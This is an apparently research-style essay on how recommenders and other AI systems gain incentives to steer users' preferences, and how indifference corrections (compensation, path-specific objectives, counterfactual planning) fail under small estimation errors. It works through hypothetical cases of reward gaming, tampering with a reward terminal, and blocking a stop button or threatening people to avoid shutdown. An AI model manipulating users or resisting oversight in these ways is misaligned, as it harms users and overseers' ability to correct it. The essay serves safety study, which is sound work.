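# Indifference to preference influence: how small errors in modelling and learning restore an AI's incentive to steer its users

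## What it means for an AI to be indifferent to influencing preferences

Recommender systems, chatbots and other AI systems can change the preferences they serve. Someone who watches one kind of video all week may come to like it more, and someone who talks a plan through with an assistant may end up wanting a different plan. Preference influence is any change in a user's preferences that the AI's behaviour causes, whether or not anybody intended it. If the AI can score higher on its objective once the preferences have changed, it has a reason to change them. One remedy is to alter the objective so that changing the user's preferences has no effect on the score. An AI with such an objective is indifferent to preference influence, meaning that it has no reason to seek it or to avoid it.

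This works in theory, but a real system has to estimate what the user wanted beforehand, what would have happened otherwise, and how good an outcome is. Every estimate is slightly wrong, and the difficulty is determining how much of the indifference remains despite those errors.

### A recommender that profits from a change of taste

Koen Holtman, who designs agents that plan with counterfactual models, gave an example that can be worked out by hand in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a critique of the remedy. A recommender chooses five posts, then suggests them to a user one at a time. Each time, the user either clicks or leaves the site. The user has a 50% chance of clicking a cat post. The chance is only 40% for the first panda post, but a user who clicks it changes their opinion of pandas and always clicks later panda posts.

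Holtman gives only these percentages; the totals here are calculated from them. Five cat posts earn 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125, or about 0.97 expected clicks. Five panda posts earn 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. Mixing them does not help. For example, a cat post followed by four pandas earns 1.3. So a system that maximises clicks shows five pandas, even though a first panda post is less likely to be clicked than a first cat post, and three visits in five end without a click. The clicks from the other two in five, where the user's taste changes, more than make up for this.

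The objective counts only clicks, but clicks depend on what the user likes, which depends partly on what the system shows. An action's influence gain is the extra return it gets by changing the user's preferences, and this makes up most of the pandas' return of 2.0. The change need not be towards any particular topic. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, in which case stirring up emotion raises the click rate whatever the topic.

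The same problem arises in settings that have nothing to do with taste. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot at a concert venue that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door and later serves drinks at the bar. At the bar, it gains a point for each drink it serves to a guest with a wristband and loses one for each drink it serves to a guest without. At the door, it loses a point whenever it asks for identification, and another whenever a human check finds a wristband decision wrong. Humans check one guest in a hundred. Each set of rules produces sensible behaviour on its own, but together they lead the robot to give everybody a wristband, because a wrong wristband loses it at most 0.01 points on average and nearly always lets it earn a full point at the bar. In both examples, the reward depends on a fact that the agent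 can change.

### A test for the incentive

A designer can often detect this kind of problem before putting any numbers in. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents the situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and the other relevant variables, and arrows for causal influence. It defines an agent as having an instrumental control incentive over a variable if the agent can raise its utility by controlling that variable. This depends on whether the decision's effect on that variable matters to the agent, apart from the decision's other effects.

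Stated exactly, the definition compares two expectations. Let X be the variable, U the agent's utility, o what the agent observes before deciding, and d some alternative decision. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X as it would be under d | o] ≠ E[U | o].

On the left side, everything is as it would be under the optimal policy, except that X takes the value it would have had under d. In Holtman's example, the optimal decision is to show five panda posts, which is worth 2.0. If d is to show five cat posts, the left side keeps the panda posts on the screen but gives the user the taste they would have had after seeing cats. The user then has only a 40% chance of clicking each panda post, and the expected total drops below even the c
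ats' 0.97. The two sides differ, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's taste.

The graphical version of the test is quicker. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. Without such a path, either the agent cannot change X or changing X cannot affect its utility, so no choice of numbers can create the incentive. If the path exists, some set of numbers produces an incentive (Carey and colleagues' proof constructs one by letting each variable on the path copy the one before it), but a particular system with that graph may have none. In the recommender, the path runs from posts through taste to clicks. The taste the user arrived with is not on such a path. The system would do better if the user had arrived loving pandas, but no choice of posts can bring that about.

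The test uses only the diagram's structure, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot compare the strength of different incentives. Suppose a designer cuts the path, but a faint effect of the posts on the user's taste still reaches the score. The diagram would then include the path again and look the same as one with no correction, so we have to quantify the incentives to tell a trivial one from a serious one.

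### Gaining from influence, ignoring it, avoiding it

An agent can gain from influencing a user's preferences, as the click maximiser does. It can also be indifferent to influencing them, or averse to it, in which case it will give something up to leave them alone. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) distinguish indifference from aversion, stressing that an agent that does not intend to affect a variable is not the same as one that tries not to affect it or tries to hold it constant.

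With Holtman's numbers, an indifferent recommender and a sufficiently averse one would both show cats, so we need to change one number to see the difference between them. Suppose the user would click each panda post with 55% chance even if their taste never changed, and a click on the first still converts them. With taste held fixed, five pandas would get about 1.16 expected clicks, against 0.97 for the cats. The indifferent recommender now shows pandas, because they suit the user's current taste better. This changes the user's taste in 55% of visits, which counts neither for nor against the plan. An averse recommender that scores clicks in the same way but subtracts a penalty for the change shows cats once the expected penalty exceeds the difference of 0.19 clicks.

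Unlike an indifferent agent, an agent that is averse to influencing its users' preferences still has a reason to control them. The preferences still feed into its utility, only with the opposite sign, so its actions can still affect its utility through them. If the agent is penalised for any change in preferences, it even has a reason to stop users from changing their minds by themselves.

An agent that is indifferent to influencing preferences will not change them to gain reward, but it will still act on a change that has already happened. Farquhar and colleagues show this with an agent on its way to an ice cream. The long path earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent that is indifferent to where the person stands takes the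 long path. But if the person ends up in the river anyway, perhaps because the agent made a random slip, the indifferent agent takes the short path at its next decision. Similarly, an indifferent recommender would serve pandas to a user who had come to like them elsewhere.

An indifferent agent may still change preferences as a by-product. Holtman notes that if every available post shifts the user's opinion, that opinion will shift whichever post the system chooses. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever topic they were shown. Removing the incentive slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. They conclude that indifference is safe only where unmotivated side effects are unlikely to do harm, a property they call stability and admit is hard to prove.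 Armstrong and Gorman raise a more troubling case, in which a preference is correlated with something the objective still counts, such as a player's liking for a weapon and their skill in using it. The agent can then learn to behave much as if it were steering the preference.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of indifference began as a way to stop an AI from resisting its own destruction. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. If the AI loses by being destroyed, it has a reason to seize the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's utility function so that it would value destruction as much as survival and gain nothing by interfering. This was attractive because the designer would not need to understand the rest of the AI's goals. By 2017, Armstrong and O'Rourke treated indifference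 as a family of methods. One use was to make a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to manipulate that event. Their paper assumes that the agent knows and uses the true model of the world.

Carey and colleagues applied the idea to user opinions in 2020. They observed that the incentive needs two links: the posts influence opinions, and the opinions influence the objective. A designer can do little about the first, so they proposed cutting the second by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In Holtman's example, a recommender of this kind shows cats. A year later, Everitt and colleagues kept the example but renamed the "control incentive" an "instrumental control incentive". One of the team explained in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post that the longer term was meant to distinguish the incentive from control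 as a side effect.

### Why exact indifference is delicate

In Armstrong's formal definition, a utility function is indifferent between two sets of possible worlds if its expected value is the same given either set. The definition is designed so that shifting probability from one set to the other does not change expected utility. But a small change in either expected value alone breaks the equality. The standard way to show this in decision theory is to improve one of the two options slightly and check whether the tie survives.

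The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone is choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal in value, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. That seems wrong, so Raz concludes that they were never equal. *Hard Choices Made Harder* draws the same contrast with a choice between a skiing trip and a beach holiday. When one trip gets slightly better, an ambivalent person stays ambivalent, but an indifferent person now prefers the improved trip. Philosophers disagree about what Raz's example proves, and some attribute the lack of a verdict to vagueness or ignorance rather than a real gap in the ranking. But they can all accept that if two options are exactly equal, any improvement to one makes it the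 better option.

An AI that maximises a numerical objective is in the position of the indifferent person. It has a number for every option, and two equal numbers stop being equal as soon as anything is added to one of them. (A lack of preference that does survive small improvements is called a preferential gap, and some researchers would rather build agents that have those.)

If a user would click two posts equally often, but one of them also shifts the user's taste, an exactly indifferent recommender scores them equally. But if a trace of the shifted taste gets into the system's estimate of the original taste, the taste-shifting post might score a millionth of a click too high. A maximiser picks the higher score however small the difference, so it shows the post that changes the user. If the error is systematic, it does so every time the choice comes up. An error in the other direction would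 make it avoid that post just as reliably.

Small errors matter most when two options are tied, but not every choice is a tie. In Holtman's original example, cats are a better choice than pandas for the corrected recommender when taste is held fixed, so an error of a millionth of a click would not change its choice. A larger error could, and how large it must be depends on how the designer writes the correction.

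## Writing a correction that removes the incentive

A designer can correct the objective by compensation or replacement. Compensation leaves the influence gain in the score and subtracts an estimate of it. Replacement scores the AI's actions using preferences that those actions cannot affect, so the gain never enters the score. Carey and colleagues use replacement when they score their recommender on the user's original opinions. Both methods give exact indifference in theory, but different errors make them fail.

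### Subtracting the gain

Armstrong and O'Rourke built their compensation for an agent that maximises one reward function, R, until a time t and another, R′, from then on. Without a correction, such an agent would use the time before t to set itself up for R′. So just after the switch they pay it a single corrective reward:

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h).

Here h is the history of everything the agent has observed and done. V*(R, h) is the most total reward the agent could expect from then on if R had stayed in force. V(R′, π, h) is the total reward it expects from then on under R′, given its policy π. The correction adds what the agent could have expected under the old reward function, R, and subtracts what it expects under the new one, R′.

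For a recommender, R can score posts by the user's original taste and R′ by their changed taste. Armstrong and O'Rourke do not discuss this case, so this application and its arithmetic are new. Holtman's user has a 40% chance of clicking the first panda post. Their taste changes when they click, so the correction C applies at that moment rather than at a fixed time. Four posts remain, and the user will now click all four if they are pandas, so V(R′, π, h) is 4. With their original taste, they would have made at most 0.9375 clicks on average, from four cat posts. C is therefore 0.9375 − 4 = −3.0625. With this correction, opening with a panda has an expected reward of 0.4 × (1 + 4 − 3.0625) = 0.775, against 0.969 for five cats, so the recommender shows cats.

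The correction works in general. Before the switch, the agent expects V(R′, π, h) from its later rewards and V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h) from the correction. The V(R′, π, h) terms cancel, leaving V*(R, h), so the agent behaves as if R would last forever. After the switch, the agent has already received the correction, so it maximises R′.

For a single action a, let T(a) be its task value, the return it would earn if it did not affect the user's preferences, and let I(a) be its influence gain. An uncorrected agent maximises T(a) + I(a). A compensated agent maximises T(a) + I(a) − Î(a), where Î(a) is the estimate of I(a) that the correction subtracts. If Î(a) is too small, the agent still has a reason to influence the user, and if it is too large, the agent has a reason to avoid doing so.

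Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the correction must be calculated with the agent's model of the world, even when that model is wrong. Suppose the agent's model predicts that a convert will click all four remaining posts, when converts really click 3.5 on average. A correction based on the true figure subtracts 3.5 from a gain that the agent counts as 4, so the agent again prefers pandas, by 0.975 to 0.969. If the correction uses the agent's wrong figure instead, the two fours cancel and the agent prefers cats, as before. The subtracted value has to match the agent's expectation, whether or not that expectation is correct. This is hard to guarantee for an agent that learns from real rewards, because the rewards come from the world and the subtraction comes from a model.

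Errors in estimating V*(R, h) cause a different problem, because this term does not cancel and is all that the agent optimizes before the switch. If the designer's estimate is too high for users who have changed, the correction itself rewards the agent for changing them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that even with an exact correction, an agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose expected reward. From their proof, the reason seems to be that the expected total before the switch is V*(R, h) whatever the agent later does under R′, so the agent has no stake in keeping the later part of the design intact. They propose subtracting only (1 − ε)V(R′, π, h), for some small ε, which should make C more stable while the agent probably still behaves as intended. With this change, the same proof gives an expected total of V*(R, h) + εV(R′, π, h). The agent now has a small stake in what happens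 after the switch, which gives a recommender a small reason to influence the user. With ε at 1%, the score for opening with a panda rises from 0.775 to 0.791, which doesn't change the agent's choice here but would if the options were otherwise tied.

The correction must also compare the right outcomes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple compensation for an agent with a shutdown button. When the agent is shut down, it receives the reward it expected once it had reached the state where shutdown happens. This makes it indifferent to shutdown in that state, but it may still gain by taking a route that avoids the state. In the paper's example, the agent accepts shutdown because the detour would slightly reduce its reward. The paper finds this arrangement brittle and suggests giving the agent the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown.

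In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe a "carefully tuned" compensatory reward, equal to the difference between two averages, one over the cases where a human lets the agent continue and one over the cases where the human tells it to shut down. The agent therefore plans by looking only at the cases where it continues. A recommender with this correction would look only at users whose taste stays the same, which can go wrong. Suppose, as before, that users click 55% of panda posts even with their original taste. Everyone who clicks a panda changes their taste, so the only users whose taste stays the same are those who left without clicking, and a plan of five pandas scores zero. The recommender avoids pandas because it is averse to changing users' taste, rather than indifferent to it.

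Carey and Everitt compare this with causal indifference, which considers what would happen if something outside the agent's control fixed the human's instruction. For taste, the agent would estimate how many clicks pandas would get if the user's taste were kept as it was, which is 1.16 in the 55% case. Causal indifference is already a form of replacement, and the agent never has to select the users whose taste happened not to change.

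### Scoring with preferences the agent cannot change

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose their own replacement, the policy counterfactual. The designer picks a default policy, and the reward depends on whether an event would have happened if the agent had always followed it. For the robot that gives everybody a wristband, the default is to check every guest's identification. The robot would lose a point for each check, but it doesn't have to carry them out. It only has to work out who would have received a wristband under that policy, namely the adults. It then gains a point for serving a guest who would have had a wristband and loses one for serving anyone else. Handing out extra wristbands no longer helps, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes to be adults.

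If X is the original event and Y is its counterfactual version, the calculation is

P(Y | h) = Σ P(s | h) × P(X | s, default policy),

with the sum running over the possible starting states s (adult or minor, in the robot's case). The second factor is the chance of the event from that starting state under the default policy. The first is how likely the starting state is, given what the agent has seen. Neither depends on the policy the agent actually follows, and Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent therefore cannot shift the expected value of Y. They call such an event unriggable.

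The agent can still learn about Y. If a human check removes a guest's wristband, the robot learns that the guest is a minor. Similarly, a recommender could treat clicks as evidence of the taste a user arrived with, but it has to allow for the effect of its own posts on those clicks. If it does this correctly, no choice of posts can be expected to push the estimate in a particular direction.

Farquhar and colleagues generalise this idea with path-specific objectives. They separate out a "delicate" part of the world, Z, which is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. For a recommender, Z is the user's preferences. The designer chooses a default action ā, and Z_ā stands for the preferences the user would have under it. The agent then scores each possible action a by

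U(a, Z_ā).

This is the utility if a had all its usual effects, except that the preferences took the values they would have had under ā. Chance events stay the same in both cases, and the agent's future actions follow an assumed policy. In the causal diagram, this amounts to deleting the arrows through which the decision affects the preferences. No path then runs from the decision through the preferences to the utility, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the preferences. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intention also requires such a path, so an agent that is optimal for the cut diagram does not intend to change the preferences either.

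If the default in Holtman's example is five cats, the path-specific objective gives five pandas a score of 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.0256 + 0.0102, or about 0.66, so the cats win with 0.97. Compensation gave the pandas a higher score, 0.775, because it credits the agent with the best plan for the old taste after the first click, rather than with the pandas it would actually show.

A designer can also cut more than the path through preferences. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent on each action's immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of the action, with no path from the action to later rewards. By the same graphical test, the agent has no control incentive over later states. It still has a control incentive over the approval, so it can still gain by swaying the overseer's judgement of the current action.

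In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) turns path-cutting into a design procedure with two diagrams. One shows the "learning world", where the agent acts and gathers data, and the other shows the "planning world", where it works out what to do. The designer finds every path in the planning world that runs from a decision through the protected variable to a reward, and deletes or reroutes arrows to cut it. The agent then finds the best action in this edited planning world and performs it in the real world.

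Holtman's example is an agent with a terminal where people can enter a new reward function. The agent can spend a step making ten paperclips, or it can use the step to enter a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step. If its planning world matches the real one, it enters the function. In the rerouted version, all future rewards use the function that was in force when planning began, so the agent would gain nothing by entering a new one and would lose the ten paperclips it could have made. Because the agent builds a new planning world at every step, it still follows a new function once people have entered one.

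Holtman calls an agent indifferent to a variable if overwriting that variable with any values would leave the expected utility in the planning world unchanged. A designer can always achieve this by deleting every reward, but the agent would then be useless. The difficulty is cutting the unwanted paths while keeping the agent's behaviour useful.

Compensation and rerouting can lead to the same behaviour. Holtman had earlier built the terminal agent by adding a compensation, called a "balancing term", to its reward, and reports that this agent behaves exactly like the rerouted one. Holtman prefers rerouting because the diagram makes the safety properties visible, whereas the balancing term is opaque and its safety properties took dense proofs to establish. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) has a similar term, the value of continuing under one reward function minus the value under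 another. So the choice between compensation and rerouting matters mainly when the calculations contain errors.

### Choosing the substitute preferences

Farquhar and colleagues offer three baselines for the preferences that go into the score. They also tried each one in a simulated recommender.

| Baseline | Preferences used in the score | What the designer needs | Version in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
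| Policy | Those the user would develop under a trusted default policy | A good enough simulation of the whole system | Recommendations chosen at random |
| State | Those that a rule predicts from the current ones | Knowledge of how preferences tend to change naturally | The user's favourite topic gains a little at each step |
| Fixed | The current or initial ones, held constant | A record of them, and little natural change | The preferences at the start |

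They consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and regard the other two as heuristics. Each is wrong about people in a different way. With a fixed baseline, the system keeps serving a user's old taste after they would have outgrown it anyway. A policy baseline includes whatever effects the default policy would have had on the user, and those may be harmful.

With any of these baselines, the substituted preferences must not depend on the agent's action, "even indirectly". This rule is easy to break by accident. Farquhar and colleagues' fixed baseline takes the preferences at the time of a decision and holds them constant for all the later steps that the decision affects. A designer might instead score each post by the user's taste just before that post, then add up the scores. This looks like a correction because each post's score excludes that post's own effect on taste.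 But a panda shown now raises the taste used to score the next panda, so the total for five pandas is again 2.0, the same as with no correction.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike propose a method that moves a population of learning systems to new environments at every step, so that they do not benefit from changes they have just made. Farquhar and colleagues find that an indirect dependence remains because the method reuses the environments every few steps, which leaves the incentive weaker but still present. A default policy could have a similar flaw. If a company keeps retraining its default recommender on users whom the main system has influenced, the default will gradually absorb that influence.

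### Which errors bring the incentive back

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of Z_ā will sometimes be inaccurate. (Beyond a single step, experiments cannot identify the effects they need without further assumptions.) But they claim that their approximations all remove the incentive anyway, because the resulting models have no directed path from the action to the preferences. A simple test, which is not from their paper, shows that whether this is true in practice depends on the kind of error.

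In the earlier example, two posts are equally clickable but only one shifts the user's taste. If both are about pandas, the persuasive post is the one that leaves the user fond of them. The recommender's estimate of the user's original taste may be badly wrong, say 60% for pandas when the true figure is 40%. But if it uses the same estimate for both posts, both score too high by the same amount. The recommender will show too many pandas, and some users will change as a result, but it has no incentive to pick the persuasive post. So Farquhar and colleagues are right about this kind of error, however large it is.

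Now suppose the recommender estimates the original taste from the user's whole click history. A user who has seen the persuasive post clicks more pandas later, and some of those clicks raise the model's estimate of how much they liked pandas originally. The estimate might be 41% after the persuasive post and 40% after the other. This is much more accurate than 60%, but the persuasive post now scores higher, so a maximiser chooses it. The diagram again has a path from the post to the score, through the influenced taste, the clicks and the estimate of the original taste. The claim fails here because the estimate breaks Farquhar and colleagues' own rule. Leaving that path out of the diagram does not help if the data used to fill it in contains the influence.

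Compensation subtracts an estimate of the influence gain from the agent's score, and any difference between that estimate and the gain included in the score remains. An error that appears equally in both values cancels out, so the agent stays indifferent, but an error in only one gives it a reason to seek or avoid influence.

With replacement, it matters more that the estimate of the user's original taste is independent of the AI's influence than that it is accurate. Replacement doesn't require estimating the influence gain, so the AI can be indifferent to influencing the user even if the estimate is quite wrong, although its recommendations will be worse. But a small error is enough to restore the incentive if the error grows with the influence. A crude estimate based only on data from before the AI's first post may therefore be safer than a more accurate one that uses everything the user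 has clicked since.

### Suppressing an incentive

Holtman prefers to say that these designs "suppress" an incentive, because cutting a path removes only what Holtman calls the direct incentive. Indirect incentives can remain through other paths. For example, Holtman describes an agent whose planning world leaves out the effect of its stop button, so it has no direct reason to stop people from pressing it. If the agent's goal is to make paperclips, it might still consider threatening people to make them help. Threats work better if the agent first blocks access to the button, which gives it an indirect reason to block access. Similarly, the terminal agent's rewards no longer depend on the terminal's future signal, but the agent could still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips.

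A recommender could also have an indirect incentive. Suppose its designer holds the user's taste fixed but has the model predict return visits directly from the posts. If panda lovers visit more often, the model will learn that panda posts bring people back. The recommender then has an incentive to show the posts that create panda lovers, even though its actions don't affect the substituted taste.

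*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader definition of an incentive to influence a person's reward function, based on how the environment actually responds. This definition includes a case that would count as an accidental side effect under the causal-diagram approach, so an agent could pass the graphical test and still have an influence incentive under it.

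Holtman notes that if errors in the learned model make the planning world differ from the real one, the best action in the plan may damage a safety mechanism in reality. Many methods can reduce this risk, but none can provably eliminate it in a complex environment that includes people.

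## Working out how much error the correction can tolerate

A correction can only be so wrong before the AI goes back to steering its users. The limit depends on how much better the best harmless action is than the influencing one, and on how hard training pushes the AI towards the highest score. The papers on indifference do not appear to give a formula for this limit. The derivation and thresholds that follow are new, and use only algebra and Holtman's percentages.

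### When influence wins

A compensated agent scores an action a by T(a) + I(a) − Î(a). Suppose the estimate Î(a) is off by e(a), so that Î(a) = I(a) + e(a). The score is then

T(a) + I(a) − [I(a) + e(a)] = T(a) − e(a).

The influence gain cancels, but the error e(a) remains. The correction subtracts too much when e(a) is positive and too little when it is negative.

Now let i be an action that influences the user and n the best action that does not. The agent chooses i if T(i) − e(i) is greater than T(n) − e(n), which rearranges to

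e(n) − e(i) > T(n) − T(i).

The left side is the difference in error between the two actions. The right side is the task margin, which is how much more task value n has than i. If the difference in error arises because i influences the user, it is the residual incentive, the advantage that influence still has under an imperfect correction. The AI chooses i when the residual incentive exceeds the task margin.

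An error that is the same for every action doesn't change their ranking, even if the correction subtracts half a click too much from each. But an error of a hundredth of a click can change the ranking if it affects only one action.

The same inequality also applies to replacement, where the score is an estimate of T(a) and e(a) is the true value minus that estimate. If the estimate of the user's original taste partly reflects their changed taste, the influencing action scores too high and e(i) is negative.

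The inequality predicts what the agent does but not why. If the recommender wrongly estimates the user's original chance of clicking a panda at 60%, as in the earlier example, five pandas score 1.38, more than the cats, even though the recommender has no incentive to influence anyone.

### Thresholds for the recommender

With taste held fixed, Holtman's five pandas have a task value of 0.660 clicks and the five cats have 0.969, a task margin of 0.309. When taste can change, the pandas get 2.0 clicks, so their influence gain is 1.340. If compensation leaves a share s of this gain in place, the pandas score 0.660 + 1.340s. This exceeds the cats' score once s passes 0.309/1.340, or about 23%.

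The shortfall s is the most task value the agent will give up per unit of gain from influence. If its compensation is 1% short, the agent will give up as much as one click of task value for every hundred clicks it gains by influencing users' preferences.

For replacement, the relevant quantity is the leak. The user's chance of clicking a panda goes from 40% to 100% after the first click, a change of 60 percentage points. If a share λ of that change gets into the estimate of the original taste, the recommender scores each later panda with a click chance of q = 0.4 + 0.6λ. The first panda stays at 40%, because the taste has not yet changed when the user sees it. The total is

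0.4 × (1 + q + q² + q³ + q⁴),

which reaches the cats' 0.969 when q is about 0.627. This corresponds to a leak of about 38%.

A leak does less damage than a shortfall of the same size because later posts count only if the user keeps clicking. With a 10% leak, q is only 46% and most simulated visits still end early, so the pandas gain about 0.07 clicks, compared with 0.13 for a 10% shortfall in compensation.

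Holtman's example can tolerate large errors of either kind, but this tolerance shrinks quickly if the user likes pandas better to begin with.

| Chance of clicking the first panda | Task value of five pandas | Task margin of the cats | Shortfall at which pandas win | Leak at which pandas win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.660 | 0.309 | 23% | 38% |
| 45% | 0.803 | 0.166 | 11% | 20% |
| 49% | 0.934 | 0.035 | 2% | 4% |
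| 50% | 0.969 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Above 50%, pandas are the better choice on task value alone, and the dangerous error is instead a correction that subtracts too much. At 55%, subtracting about 12% too much makes the recommender show cats to someone who prefers pandas.

The thresholds also depend on how many posts the recommender plans. With 20 posts instead of five, the task margin barely changes (to 0.333), because few users with their original taste would stay for the later posts. But a convert now clicks 20 pandas, so the influence gain rises to 7.3 and compensation can fall only 4.5% short. With 100 posts, the limit for compensation is below 1%. The limit for a leak settles at about 33%, because a leak raises the estimated taste by the same amount however many posts are planned. In this example, replacement therefore tolerates long planning horizons much better than compensation.

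Armstrong and O'Rourke's compensation starts with a smaller margin, because it gives the pandas 0.775 rather than 0.660. Their ε, the share of the later reward left uncompensated, could rise to about 12% before the recommender chose pandas. If the first panda had a 49% chance of a click, the limit would be just under 1%, so an ε of 1%, harmless in the original example, would make the recommender choose pandas again.

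### Ties that the correction creates

Suppose a recommender can put either of two equally clickable captions on the same panda post, and one of them leaves users fonder of pandas. Without a correction, the recommender clearly prefers that caption. An exact correction makes the recommender indifferent between the two.

If the correction misses a share s of the influence gain I, a caption with task value T scores T + sI. The captions all have the same task value, so their ranking depends only on I and is the same for every positive s. A correction that removes 99.9% of the influence gain therefore leaves the recommender choosing the same caption as it would with no correction. If there were 50 equally clickable captions, it would choose the one with the largest influence gain.

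The nearest published result concerns reward functions in general. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses how an optimal agent's behaviour changes when its reward function changes slightly. If the reward is wrong by at most ε at each step, the optimal long-run value of any action moves by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent puts on the next step's reward relative to this one's. The agent's choice of action can still change abruptly. Xu proves that if two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either of them the only optimal one. A policy that randomises evenly between the tied actions also changes abruptly.

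Xu also proves that the optimal policy is stable where the best action is unique and remains so for all nearby reward functions. With finitely many actions, the agent's choice therefore does not change until the error reaches some size. Xu's bound on the values suggests how large that error must be. Two values can each move by up to ε/(1 − γ), in opposite directions, so the best action stays best as long as its lead exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 and an error of 0.001 per step, a lead above 0.2 is enough. This assumes the worst case, in which every step's error pushes the same way, but a leak can come close to it if it favours influence at every step.

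Xu's proof uses whichever change in reward breaks the tie in the chosen direction. A random error would favour the persuasive caption only about half the time, but leaks and shortfalls add part of the influence gain back to the score, so they favour influence whenever that gain is positive.

*IncentRL* (2026) gives a small worked example of how abrupt the change can be. An agent chooses between an action that respects a stated preference but earns nothing and one that goes against the preference but earns a reward of 1. The designer sets the weight on the preference. At a weight of 0.72 the agent takes the reward, and at 0.73 it chooses the action that earns nothing. The two actions tie at about 0.7213, where any mixture of them is optimal.

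Designers who want an AI to be indifferent between being shut down early and late face the same difficulty. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls the point of exact indifference a knife edge and expects designers to achieve it only rarely. A corrected recommender has an easier task in one respect. It needs exact indifference only when its best options differ solely in how they influence the user's preferences, so it doesn't have to be indifferent between cats and pandas.

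### How hard the agent optimises

A small residual incentive need not mean a small amount of influence, since a maximiser switches completely once that incentive passes the task margin.

Developers often train language models in a way that softens this. They start from a reference policy π0, usually the model before this stage of training, and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. Training maximises the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old ones. The best policy for this objective is proportional to

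π0(a) × exp(score(a)/β).

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for a finite set of actions, and *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same form for whole sequences of steps.

Write m for the task margin and δ for the residual incentive. The influencing action's score exceeds the other's by δ − m, so the odds of choosing it are

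π0(i)/π0(n) × exp((δ − m)/β).

An exact correction would make δ zero, so the error multiplies the odds of influence by exp(δ/β). The same residual incentive of 0.01 clicks gives a factor of 1.1 when β is 0.1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.001. The two captions have no task margin between them. If the reference policy picks the persuasive one 1% of the time, training raises this to 1.1% with β at 0.1 and to more than 99% with β at 0.001.

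Only the ratio of δ to β matters, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the scores. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which trains language models on mathematics, tries a β of 0.04 and describes it as substantially larger than its usual setting. If the scores were on the same scale as the clicks here, a β of 0.04 would turn a residual incentive of 0.01 into a factor of 1.28. The larger β delayed the collapse of training but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method, so developers have a reason to keep β small that is unrelated to users' preferences.

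*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs a policy's closeness to the original model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to the goal of maximising expected return. The KL penalty only opposes that pressure, and must be carefully tuned to do so. The proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows that the penalty keeps the probability of every action the reference policy allows above zero, but this helps little if the harmless caption's probability is one in several hundred.

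Xu proves a bound for a related method, which rewards the policy for staying random and has a temperature α in place of β. An error of at most ε in the reward shifts the policy's probabilities by at most

ε/(2α(1 − γ)),

measured by total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. For a single decision (γ = 0) with ε at 0.01 and α at 0.1, no probability can move by more than 5 percentage points. If α is 0.001, or if α stays at 0.1 but γ is 0.99, the formula gives 5, or 500 percentage points, which rules nothing out. So randomness guarantees stability only when the temperature is large compared with the error accumulated over the whole horizon, and Xu notes that the agent pays for it by choosing worse actions more often.

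Stronger optimisation, meaning a lower β, can also make a correction more reliable. Suppose a recommender starts out equally likely to choose Holtman's five cats or five pandas. With an exact correction and β at 0.1, it still shows pandas about 4.4% of the time, and a residual incentive of 0.01 raises this only to 4.8%. With β at 0.001, it almost never shows them in either case, because the task margin of 0.309 is far larger than the residual incentive. Where the residual incentive is larger than the margin, lowering β makes the correction much less reliable.

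### Whether ties are too rare to matter

One objection is that real options hardly ever tie. Two posts picked from a catalogue will differ at least slightly in their click rates. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which analyses how training narrows a model's range of strategies, likewise treats exactly equal rewards as unlikely in practice.

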